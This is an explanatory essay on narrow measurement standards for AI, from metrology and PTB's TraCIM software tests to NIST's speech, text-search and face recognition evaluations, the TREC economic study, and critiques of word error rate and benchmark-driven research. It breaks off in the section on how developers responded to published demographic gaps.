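# Narrow measurement standards for AI systems and their effects on what developers optimise

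## What a narrow measurement standard is

A narrow measurement standard is an agreed way of measuring one quantity on a defined task, with fixed data, procedure and scoring rule. A familiar example in artificial intelligence (AI) is the word error rate, the number of mistakes a speech recogniser makes per hundred words spoken. When developers test their systems on the same recordings under the same rules, anyone can compare the results.

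National institutes of metrology, the science of measurement, do much of this work. They maintain their countries' measurement standards, and they include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) in France. The vocabulary they bring to AI comes from their older work on physical quantities such as length and mass.

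### Measuring a steel rod

Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius it warms. A rod that is exactly one metre long at 20 °C is therefore about 36 micrometres longer at 23 °C. Both lengths are real, so an inspector reporting the rod's length needs to know which one the customer means.

The measurand is the quantity the inspector intends to measure. The definition comes from the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which is run by eight international organisations. Its entry *2.3 measurand* uses the same example of a rod. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C and the rod is at 23 °C, the inspector has to correct the reading.

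*20 °C* (Doiron, 2007) uses the letters of the US Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, to trace how 20 °C became the reference temperature for measuring length. The official definition of the metre referred to the temperature of melting ice, British engineers preferred 62 °F, and the gauge maker C. E. Johansson sold blocks that were correct at 66 °F. The disagreement mattered in practice because brass expands about twice as much as steel, so a brass part and a steel part that fit together at 0 °C may not fit at 20 °C. Negotiations took some twenty years, until the International Committee for Weights and Measures settled on 20 °C in 1931. The case for 20 °C was that people assemble parts at about room temperature, since no experiment could have shown any one temperature to be the true one. A measurand therefore rests partly on a convention, and a good convention suits the way people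 will use the result.

The correction is also uncertain. If the thermometer may be wrong by half a degree, the corrected length may be wrong by about 6 micrometres, and imperfect knowledge of how much this particular steel expands adds more uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the result. JCGM's entry *2.26 measurement uncertainty* defines it statistically, as a number describing the spread of those values, such as a standard deviation. Metrologists still disagree about the wording. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two thirds of about 450 respondents at a 2025 webinar favoured a plainer definition, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Half also wanted more justification for the change, the working groups could not agree, and the current draft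 keeps the statistical version.

The inspector's gauge must also be accurate. Under JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability*, a result is traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. For lengths, the chain used to end at a platinum-iridium bar kept at the international bureau near Paris. The United States worked from a copy, bar No. 27. JCGM notes that such a chain does not guarantee that a result is good enough for a given purpose or free of mistakes.

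### Checking software against reference data

Measurements increasingly depend on a final calculation. A machine that inspects an engine part, for example, may touch it at a few dozen points, and software then calculates the cylinder that best fits them. Calibrating the probe does not correct errors in that calculation. *Online Validation of Metrological Software Using the TraCIM System* (Härtig, Müller and colleagues, 2015) reported that such processing contributes significantly to measurement uncertainty, sometimes more than any other source, and that seemingly trivial faults are often the cause.

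PTB's TraCIM service (Traceability for Computationally-Intensive Metrology) has tested fitting software since 2015. It uses reference data, which are inputs whose correct answers the evaluator already knows. *Validation of software development and analysis tools using TraCIM*, a project page from EURAMET, the European association of metrology institutes, calls each input and its answer a "reference pair".

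A software maker orders a test and receives a key, which its program sends to PTB's server to get test data. For one common type of fit, the data are 44 clouds of points, each with 8 to 50 points lying near a line, plane, circle, cylinder, cone or sphere. The program fits the shape to each cloud and returns its results, such as the position and radius of a circle. PTB's software then subtracts the reference values from these results. Each difference has to stay within a limit that takes account of the largest error the maker has declared permissible and the small uncertainty of the reference value. For positions and radii, the default permissible error is 0.0001 mm, which is also the smallest PTB accepts. If even one value is outside its limit, the maker does not get the certificate.

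PTB can produce a test's correct answers by running trusted software on a cloud of points, or it can start with an answer and construct points for which that answer is correct. *Validation of SI-based digital data of measurement using the TraCIM system* (Hutzschenreuter, Müller and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules that apply. At least three independent programs have to confirm each reference pair, the test has to resemble practical work, and it may have only one correct result. The last rule requires a precisely defined measurand. If a hole is slightly uneven, "the radius of this hole" is not precise enough, because the circle that minimises the sum of squared distances to the points differs from the circle that minimises the largest distance. PTB therefore offers separate tests for the two kinds of fit.

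By 2021, users in 21 countries had obtained more than 90 certifications. That is a modest number, but each certification applies to a precisely stated calculation. According to PTB's *TraCIM* page, the institute has begun developing tests for AI-based software in medicine and manufacturing.

### Four things that people call a standard

JCGM's entry *5.1 measurement standard* notes that the English word "standard" can mean either a reference for measuring (in French, *étalon*) or a written specification (*norme*). In discussions of AI, it often also means a benchmark or a pass mark.

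| Meaning | What it is | Who usually produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement standard | A reference or agreed procedure for determining a quantity | Metrology institutes | A 1 kg mass with a stated uncertainty; TraCIM's reference pairs |
| Written standard | A document setting out terms, methods or requirements | ISO and IEC; in Europe, CEN and CENELEC | The international vocabulary of metrology |
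| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems | Researchers, in universities and companies | A set of recordings scored by word error rate |
| Pass mark | The result a product must reach before someone may sell or use it | Regulators, sometimes buyers | A maximum error rate in a regulation or contract |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through committees of national bodies, which comment and vote on drafts. Their draft of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which defines the terms above, went to a vote between April and July 2026, after JCGM's working group had dealt with more than 750 comments on an earlier version. In January 2025, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, forecast that a framework for assessing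 AI products would go to a vote in July 2026, according to Zeuner and Couvreur's *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (2025). Zeuner and Couvreur, who work at the Swiss metrology institute METAS, complained that AI product cycles take a fraction of the time needed to produce a standard.

Metrology institutes mostly leave deciding what is good enough to others. NPL's position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* offers testing methods and reference data, but says that continuing assessment of AI products against requirements probably belongs with regulators and specialised organisations. This division is sensible, since knowing that a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong does not settle whether a hospital should use it. The division is not always strict, though. In TraCIM, the institute sets the test and issues the certificate,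 while the software maker chooses the permissible error. To interpret a claim that a product "meets the standard", one therefore needs to know which kind of standard it refers to and who set the limit.

### The word error rate

To score a speech recogniser, an evaluator needs a correct transcript (the reference), normally one that a person has written, and a count of the edits that separate it from the machine's version. NIST's *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2021), the rules for a test in 15 languages with little training data, gives the usual formula:

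$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), *D* the number of deletions (missing words), *I* the number of insertions (extra words) and *N* the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the ten-word reference is "the patient did not take the blue pills on Monday" and the machine writes "the patient did not take blue bills on a Monday". It has substituted "bills" for "pills", deleted the second "the" and inserted "a", which makes three errors over ten words, or 30%. The machine missed only two of the ten spoken words, but the inserted word also counts as an error. With enough insertions, the rate can exceed 100%.

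The formula alone does not define what is being measured. Someone also has to decide, for instance, whether "eighteen thousand" and "18,000" are the same. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) treats them as equal and ignores capitals and punctuation. It also leaves out the last line of any call that ended within four seconds of that line, a rule that affected 13 calls for one system and none for another. NIST ignored capitals in its main test, but in an additional test for three of the languages it counted a wrongly capitalised word as an error, as a rough check on proper names. These decisions help define what is measured, as specifying 20 °C does for the steel rod. In the condition that every team had to enter, NIST's plan also limited training to ten hours of speech in the language concerned and barred teams from inspecting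 the evaluation recordings, even after the test, because NIST might reuse them.

The count doesn't measure how important each word is. If the machine drops "not" from the sentence above, the patient appears to have taken the pills, but the error rate is 10%, the same as if it had dropped "the".

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word error rate reflects how much transcription errors matter in medicine. They took what patients said in 21 real telephone calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations with family doctors, and asked two clinicians whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The word error rate matched the clinicians' ratings poorly, as did more elaborate measures that compare meaning. The team then tuned a language model to imitate the ratings, and it reached 90% accuracy. These results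 call for some caution because most of the team works for Ufonia, whose automated telephone service supplied the calls. The clinicians also agreed on only 79% of the 298 cases before they met to settle their differences, whereas two people who apply the same counting rules to the same pair of texts should get the same total.

Other researchers keep the count and report a second number beside it. *Beyond WER* (2026) reports the share of medical dialogues with a negation error, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". The study of Spanish negotiations has a separate error rate for sums of money. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) lists several rates that weight errors by importance, including one for live subtitling. All of these require deciding which errors matter, and a decision that suits a clinic will not suit a price negotiation. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker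 Speech Recognition* (2025) does not make that decision. It notes that a missing negation may alter the meaning while a missing filler word hardly matters, but considers only errors that an algorithm can detect reliably.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The word error rate has high construct validity as a measure of word-for-word transcription, but much lower validity as a measure of whether a doctor can safely rely on the transcript.

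### Why a general-purpose model is harder to pin down

A speech recogniser has one job, and testing it means having it do that job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can be used in many ways its developer did not specify. The same model may draft a contract and answer a question about medication. Zeuner and Couvreur describe the resulting number of use cases as nearly indefinite, and add that an AI application, unlike an ordinary instrument, may change its behaviour once it is in operation.

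In October 2024 LNE's head of AI evaluation went through the principles of metrology with the directors of the metrology institutes and asked which apply to generative AI. Delaborde (2024), in *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology*, found metrics that the AI community commonly accepts, but no units of measurement, and a lack of reference values and reference methods. Some of this is also true of speech recognition, since word error rates are not based on a chain of calibrations. But a recogniser's output can be compared with a reference transcript, on which careful listeners will mostly agree. Nobody can write an equivalent reference for a letter of advice, because two excellent letters may have hardly a sentence in common, so TraCIM's rule of one correct result cannot be applied.

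Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the properties people most want to know about, such as capability, fairness or robustness, overlap and lack firm definitions. Evaluators have to infer these properties from answers to test questions, much as psychologists infer intelligence. Good results in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Perrier proposes a formal theory of measurement for AI but has so far only outlined it.

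An evaluator can restrict the test to questions with a single checkable answer, as in a multiple-choice examination. The test then has a well-defined measurand again, namely the share of these questions that this version of the model answers correctly under these conditions. But when someone presents the result as a measure of reasoning or medical competence, the gap between what was tested and what is claimed is far larger than it was for a transcript.

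National bodies such as NIST now test general-purpose models, even though nobody can list the uses of these models in advance. This raises three questions. What did narrow standards achieve in fields where the task stayed fixed? How much of the method carries over to general-purpose models? And how does a published score affect the priorities of developers who compete on it, given Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target?

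## How shared tests advanced speech recognition and text search

NIST has tested speech recognisers since 1987 and search systems since 1992. In both fields it used the common task method, in which many teams work on the same problem with the same data and an outside body scores the results. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, provided much of the early money. Both technologies improved a great deal while the tests ran, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement the tests caused.

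### How a common task works

The sponsor first chooses a task and a measure of success, such as transcribing news broadcasts with as few word errors as possible. NIST or a partner collects the data, prepares the correct answers and gives teams part of the material to develop their systems. Later the teams receive material they have not seen, run their systems on it and send back the output. NIST scores everyone's output in the same way, and the teams meet at a workshop to compare results and explain their methods.

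The Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1988 with DARPA's support, tested programs on messages their developers had not seen, as Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) recount in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. Teams used a set of sample military messages to write programs that extracted facts from such messages. Shortly before each conference, they received new messages and had to process them without changing the program. The organisers then compared the output with an answer key that people had written.

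DARPA adopted shared tests partly out of distrust. Speaking at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman said they were an attempt to guard against fraud, and turned out to have other uses. A contractor who picks the examples for a demonstration can make a weak system look good. This is much harder when the sponsor controls the test material and someone else scores the results.

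The method also helped to win funding. An AI boom in the late 1970s had ended in a long slump, the "AI winter". Charles Wayne of DARPA restored funding in the mid-1980s by making evaluation central to his programme. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in the United States at the time.

Liberman thought the most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication among scientists. A university group that could not afford to collect and transcribe its own recordings could now work on the same material as a large company. Because everyone reported the same measure on the same data, researchers could see which techniques worked and drop the others. Someone from a fairly large search company told Rowe and colleagues that the workshops and papers had saved him from pursuing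 several lines of research that others had already found unpromising. Church and Hestness recall that few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but almost all did ten years later.

### Speech recognition from newspapers to news broadcasts

From about 1992, the speech tests used recordings of people reading aloud from newswire texts, including *The Wall Street Journal*. This gave NIST well-controlled conditions but left out most of what makes real speech difficult to recognise, such as hesitation, telephone lines, background music and changes of microphone. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's account of these tests, programme managers generally set harder tasks once systems had clearly made substantial progress.

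In 1995 NIST ran a trial of speech recognition on radio broadcasts, using the business programme *Marketplace*. The best system had a word error rate of 27%. This encouraged the organisers to have the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, acquire the rights to a large collection of radio and television news. Annual tests on broadcast news followed, and by 1998 the lowest error rate was 13.5%.

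The speech recognition error rate halved between 1995 and 1998, although the two tests used different recordings. The 1995 material came from one broadcast programme, while the 1998 test used three hours of stories drawn at random from a broader collection. Whenever NIST moved to a new kind of speech, it changed what the error rate measured, so the results over the years do not form a single series. The tests were also not the only reason for the decline. NIST attributes it to better technology and more training material, though supplying that material was part of the research programme.

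IBM's system came first in 1998, but NIST found no statistically significant difference between it and the systems from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. One of those might well have come first on a different set of recordings.

The 1998 test had a second condition, which limited computing time to less than ten times the length of the recording. The best unrestricted system took about 2,000 times the length of the recording, or nearly twelve weeks for an hour of news. Under the limit, the best error rate was 16.1%, from a team at Cambridge and the company Entropic. Their system used about 200 times less computing time than the best unrestricted system but made 2.6 more errors per hundred words. The error rate alone did not reflect this difference in speed, which would have mattered to anyone who wanted to use a recogniser.

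### How TREC judges relevance

For search, evaluators use two measures that Cyril Cleverdon applied in the late 1950s at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all documents found}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

If a collection contains 20 relevant documents and a system returns ten, eight of them relevant, its precision is 80% and its recall 40%. Returning more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

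To calculate recall, an evaluator has to know which documents in the collection are relevant. That is feasible when the collection is small, and before 1991 the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. Commercial search services had far more documents and doubted that laboratory results would carry over. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton of Cornell University tried to persuade DIALOG, an online search service, to adopt some of his statistical methods. DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tested them on large collections.

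Wayne then asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to build a large test collection for a DARPA programme. The collection had about 750,000 documents, some 60 times as many as its predecessors. Harman proposed opening it to all researchers and holding a competition, which became the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). About 25 organisations took part in the first TREC in 1992.

Reading all 750,000 documents for a single query, at a minute each, would take one person about six years of full-time work. TREC instead used pooling, which Karen Sparck Jones of Cambridge and Keith van Rijsbergen of Glasgow had proposed in 1975. Each system ranks the documents for a query, and the organisers put the top 100 from every system into one pool. With 25 systems, the pool has at most 2,500 documents, and usually fewer because the lists overlap. An assessor, often a former intelligence analyst hired by NIST,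 reads these and marks each one as relevant or not.

Pooling treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant, on the assumption that at least one system would have ranked any relevant document highly. TREC therefore measures recall against the relevant documents that the participating systems found between them. A later system that works in a new way may get no credit for finding relevant documents that all the others missed.

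Each round of TREC takes a year. Participants get the documents around March and the queries in late spring, and most have six to eight weeks to return their results. The assessors finish in the autumn, and the workshop follows in November. In the early rounds, systems searched a fixed collection with new queries and also ran fixed queries on a stream of new documents. From 1994 TREC added further tasks, called tracks, which came to cover web pages, video, spam, genomics and legal documents.

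Text search offers better evidence of progress than the speech tests, because one group of researchers kept the collection fixed. Rowe and colleagues report that Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. The group's own system, SMART, had gained 20% to 25% a year on average. Some of this improvement may reflect growing familiarity with the collection.

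Some of the work also reached products. Eric Brewer, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, based the Inktomi search engine on a formula that William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC, according to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian credited TREC with having "revitalized research on information retrieval", but added that it had less influence on web search after the early 2000s, when its collections became much smaller than those of the search companies.

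### What the economic study counted

In 2008 NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate what TREC had been worth. Rowe and colleagues, who carried out the study, considered asking researchers how much time and material TREC had saved them, as earlier studies of NIST programmes had done. But in interviews researchers had trouble answering, and many said that without TREC they would have done different research. The team instead used contingent valuation, a survey technique from environmental economics that asks people what something without a market price, such as clean air, is worth to them.

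The survey used a bidding game. It calculated an opening figure, *Y*, from the size of the respondent's organisation:

$$Y = (M + N \times R \times V \times P) \times X$$

*M* is the price of membership in the Linguistic Data Consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. *N* is the number of researchers working on search, and *R* is the share of them whose work the respondent knew. *V* is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000, and *X* is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. *P* is a percentage that starts at 50%.

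If a company had ten such researchers, all known to the respondent, and had used TREC for five years, the survey would first ask whether TREC had contributed at least $4.7 million of value. If the respondent said yes, *P* rose to 70% and the figure to $6.1 million. If the respondent said no, *P* dropped to 25% and the figure to $2.8 million. The questions continued until the answer changed. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening figure in this kind of questioning can influence the value people settle on.

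The team added up the benefits that US organisations reported, then estimated the benefits to organisations that had not replied in proportion to their research spending. To compare sums from different years, it discounted them all to 1991 at 7% a year.

| 2009 dollars | Benefits that respondents reported | Including estimates for other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits, 1992–2009 | $105 million | $153 million |
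| Benefits discounted to 1991 | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs discounted to 1991 | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |

By these figures, each dollar spent on TREC returned between $3.35 and $5.07. The study gives the investment before discounting as $41.7 million in one sentence, but its yearly figures and its breakdown by funder both add up to about $29 million. The reported benefits exceed both amounts.

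The ratios look more precise than they are. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million in reported benefits, but only 28 of the 93 US respondents worked for companies, so about 86% of the total depends on the judgement of at most 28 people. The team recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society for search researchers, and it acknowledges that people who had benefited were probably more likely to reply.

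Respondents also interpreted the question differently. In follow-up interviews, people from companies typically said they had estimated what it would have cost to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. Academics, who could not have raised that much money, mostly estimated how much work they would have wasted. The study adds these two different quantities together.

Survey respondents also estimated how much faster people could find things on the web in 2009 than in 1999, leaving aside better computers, and how much of the gain was due to TREC. Their average answers imply that a search took about half as long, with TREC responsible for 32% of the improvement. From this, Rowe and colleagues calculated that TREC had saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. They sensibly left this figure out of the benefit-cost ratios, since both answers were highly subjective and people with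 slower search engines might have searched less.

### What would have happened without NIST?

Any estimate of what TREC achieved depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. Rowe and colleagues assumed that nobody would have set up a similar programme at any time up to 2009. They had found no other organisation working on the problem in the early 1990s, and Wayne told them that another agency or a private company would probably have lacked Harman's vision. But Wayne had helped to start TREC, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that another government agency might eventually have done something similar.

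The result depends heavily on this assumption. By the study's yearly figures, respondents' benefits up to the end of 1996 came to $13.4 million, about an eighth of the $105 million total. If another agency had launched an equally good programme in 1997, TREC would have been responsible for little more than that. It would still have been worthwhile, since it had cost $7.2 million by then.

NIST has used counterfactuals of this kind for many years. In *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, Link and Scott (2012) reviewed 17 studies of NIST's work on subjects such as cholesterol measurement, data encryption and the sulphur content of fuel, but none of TREC. They argue that industry would often have tried to do the work itself if NIST had not. They therefore count as benefits what industry would have spent on a replacement, plus any loss from the replacement being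 worse. The traditional method in economics instead compares the world before and after an innovation.

Suppose NIST spends $4 million on a test collection that companies would otherwise have built, equally well, for $10 million. The benefit is $10 million and the benefit-to-cost ratio is 2.5, regardless of how much the collection improved search engines. A ratio above 1 then means that NIST did the job for less money than industry would have, but it does not measure how far the technology would have lagged without the collection. The companies' valuations in the TREC study are largely of this kind, so they are weak evidence that search would have been much worse without TREC.

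Link and Scott acknowledge that none of the 17 studies has formal confidence intervals, often because there were too few respondents. One study had only seven, although these were all the US manufacturers in the programme concerned. Link and Scott also warn against comparing the studies' ratios, because the studies differ in which benefits they count. They consider the estimates conservative because most studies leave out benefits that nobody could quantify. Those omissions may make the estimates too low, but being too pessimistic about what would have happened without the programmes would make them too high. NIST also commissioned most of this work, and Albert Link co-wrote both the review and the TREC study.

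In January 2026 NIST published a proposal for better evaluation of AI standards by Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) covers written standards rather than shared tests, but the difficulty is the same. Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and hardly any on standards for AI. She proposes stating in advance how a standard should lead to the desired result, collecting data before it takes effect, and comparing adopters with a similar group of non-adopters.

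Difference in differences, one of the methods Lane lists, compares the change at firms that adopt a standard with the change at other firms. If faults in adopters' products fall from 10% to 6% while faults in other firms' products fall from 10% to 8%, the better estimate of the standard's effect is a drop of two percentage points, rather than four. This can still mislead, because firms that help to write or adopt a voluntary standard may differ from the rest to begin with. Lane notes that the approach is well tested in fields such as development economics and medicine, but that nobody has yet applied it to standards.

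The effect of the 1990s tests on speech recognition would be hard to isolate. One possible comparison is with machine translation, where DARPA's testing had been modest, as Sparck Jones (2001) pointed out in *Automatic language and information processing*. A sentence has many acceptable translations but usually only one correct transcript, so translation is harder both to test and to automate. If speech recognition improved faster, either the tests or the nature of the task could be the reason.

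The case for the tests therefore rests mainly on how they worked. They gave researchers large collections that few could have built alone and a way to check one another's claims, which very likely made some difference. The economic studies support the view that NIST provided both at a reasonable price, but we can't work out from them how many years of progress the tests were worth.

### What the scores left out

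Sparck Jones had helped invent pooling, but by 2001 she thought that DARPA's way of testing had become too dominant. She complained that the tests assessed a system in isolation, when its value depends on what people are trying to do with it. She summed up her advice as "Don't look at the system, look at its role".

In one of her examples, a person is looking for documents on modern laser printing. A system's fifth result is a document about lasers with a paragraph on printing, and its tenth is a document about printing with a very similar paragraph on lasers. Both are relevant, so a system that returns the two in reverse order gets the same score. But what the person learns from the first document affects whether the second is still useful. TREC judged each document separately, so its scores could not reflect this. She also wrote that researchers had become obsessed with percentage improvements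 in average precision, even though precision in ordinary use had levelled off at 30% to 40%.

She argued that few people want a transcript of speech for its own sake. If a flight enquiry system mishears part of a request, it can ask a question, and the caller may still get the right answer in the same number of turns. A search engine for recordings mostly ignores small words such as "the", so errors in them do no harm.

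NIST's own results support her second point. In 1998 it tested search in about 100 hours of broadcast news, using mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards systems for ranking relevant items near the top. A team from the University of Massachusetts scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with the output of a speech recogniser. Search results worsened only gradually as word error rates rose across a wide range. Errors in names of people, places and organisations best predicted how much search results would worsen. Halving the overall word error rate would have improved search less than the figure suggests.

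The problem was more serious where a task had no natural right answer. DARPA's tests of information extraction required systems to fill in forms with facts from a text, such as the reason for a terrorist incident. Sparck Jones imagined a report that "Ruritanian Nativists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandian delinquencies". The reason might be that the victim was a Grandian, a prominent Grandian or an official representative of Grandia. The best answer depends on what the form is for, which the tests did not specify.

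She agreed that the tests had done much to improve speech recognition, where researchers had converged on an effective statistical technique, hidden Markov models. She also thought the tests were useful for developing basic technology, and she did not want to abolish them. She admitted that tests with real users are much harder and more expensive. DARPA had already done some of what she wanted, since its evaluation of automatic summaries included a test of whether they helped people judge if a document was relevant.

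TREC also had an interactive track, although Sparck Jones objected that it left out practical matters such as display design. Researchers seem to have valued it less than the standard tests. In the survey by Rowe and colleagues, 26% of those who had used the interactive track called it very important for their research, against 77% for the basic search track. This is some evidence that narrow tests gave researchers what they needed, but the survey did not ask search users, so it is poor evidence of what they needed.

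Liberman's account supports a better defence of narrow measures. If the main benefits were shared data and quicker communication, a measure could help a field without matching what users want, as long as improvements on it usually helped users too. That was plausible when recognisers got one word in four wrong. It is less plausible once the remaining errors hardly affect users, and by then researchers may be used to competing on the measure.

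In 2019, Church and Hestness described a similar problem in language research. They feared that the literature was turning into a giant leaderboard, where publication depended on better numbers and little else, and authors no longer had to explain why a method worked. Still, they did not want to return to the days before evaluation, when the "Highest Paid Person's Opinion" tended to win arguments. Kenneth Church had helped bring about the change. In the 1990s he and his colleagues had wanted only "a seat at the table" for work based on data, but he later wrote that their success had left little room for anything else. He and Hestness recommended that researchers ask whether a test is reliable and valid, as psychologists do, and favour systems that do many jobs well over those that excel on a single dataset, as computer engineers do.

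## Face recognition tests and how police used the results

For its speech and search tests, NIST sent teams the test material and scored what they returned. For its face recognition evaluation, developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. NIST long called this evaluation the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

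NPL has tested face recognition for the British police in a similar way. The police still had to decide how many false matches to accept in return for more leads, a decision that a metrology institute has no authority to make.

### How NIST runs the evaluation

The photographs come from US government files, such as police mugshots and visa applications. They are sequestered, meaning that the evaluator keeps them secret so that developers cannot train their systems on them. Developers can still learn something from each result. A company that submitted fifty slightly different versions could advertise whichever scored best, and part of its lead would come from luck with these particular photographs. NIST slows this down by limiting submissions, in recent years to about one algorithm per developer every four months.

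Most of the software NIST tests comes from companies, and a little comes from universities. Much of it is still at the prototype stage, so a product on sale may perform differently from the tested version.

To compare two photographs, the software uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then calculates a score for how similar the two lists are. The network usually was not trained on photographs of the people being compared, but it has learned from other people's photographs which features tend to distinguish one person from another. Developers choose their own scales, so a score of 0.8 from one product does not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

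Face recognition has become much more accurate. By NIST's figures, the best software failed to find the right person in about 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, by which time developers had switched to deep neural networks. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the software British police use to search custody photographs ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL used different photographs and a much smaller database than NIST, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but NPL's result suggests that, with good photographs, software can now almost always find a person who is in the database.

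Most of the remaining difficulty concerns people who are not in the database.

### Two kinds of error

A face recognition system reports a match only when the similarity score is above the operating threshold, which the organisation using the system normally sets.

A face recognition system scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below the threshold, as when a phone fails to recognise its owner. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that reach it, as when a phone unlocks for a stranger. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a buyer can learn little from either rate alone.

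When police search a database, the software compares one photograph (the probe) with a great many others. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. If the software makes *N* separate comparisons, each with the same small chance of a false match, the two rates are related as follows:

$$\text{false positive identification rate} = 1 - (1 - \text{false match rate})^N$$

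A false match rate of 3 in 100,000 is very low for unlocking a phone. But at that rate, about 3% of searches for people who are not in a database of 1,000 would return a false match. The figure would rise to 26% with 10,000 people in the database and 95% with 100,000. Police who search large databases therefore need a much stricter threshold than a phone does. These percentages are only a guide, because some search software does more than compare photographs one by one. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* advises measuring such software in separate search tests.

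The harm from an error also depends on how the system is used. If a passport gate rejects a traveller, they can usually try again. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that in a search for passport fraud, a false match could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a missed match would help the fraudster.

Investigators sometimes use no threshold at all. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is among them. Its false positive identification rate is 100% by definition, and the outcome depends on the people who review the list. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people do this poorly and that their ability varies a good deal, even with plenty of time.

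### The 2019 study of demographic groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Earlier research had raised this concern, but two of the most cited studies had tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, rather than software that recognises individuals. NIST set out to measure these differences in face recognition.

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The four collections were mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at US border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the others, the team used country of birth and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, so that birthplace would be a reasonable stand-in for race.

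False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults.

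Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Large gaps were therefore common in 2019 but avoidable.

False negatives depended more on photo quality than false positives did. In mugshots, which police take with standardised lighting, Black and white Americans had the lowest false negative rates. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better cameras and lighting could reduce that gap but would do less to reduce false positives, which NIST says occur even in pristine photos, mainly because two people's faces are alike.

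Grother and colleagues also criticised the common practice of setting a separate threshold for each group before comparing error rates. Suppose that at the threshold a border agency uses, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. A researcher may adjust the threshold for each group until both have a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and then compare false non-matches. The hundredfold gap no longer appears in the paper, but travellers still experience it because the agency applies one threshold to everyone. Error rates are meaningful only when the test conditions are stated, and here the relevant condition is a single fixed threshold.

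### Did publishing the gaps change what developers worked on?

In July 2022, NIST followed the study with a report on how to summarise differences between groups. Its web page now lists each one-to-one algorithm's scores on several such summaries, in tables last updated in March 2025. The false match scores cover 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares pairs of people of the same sex, age band and region.

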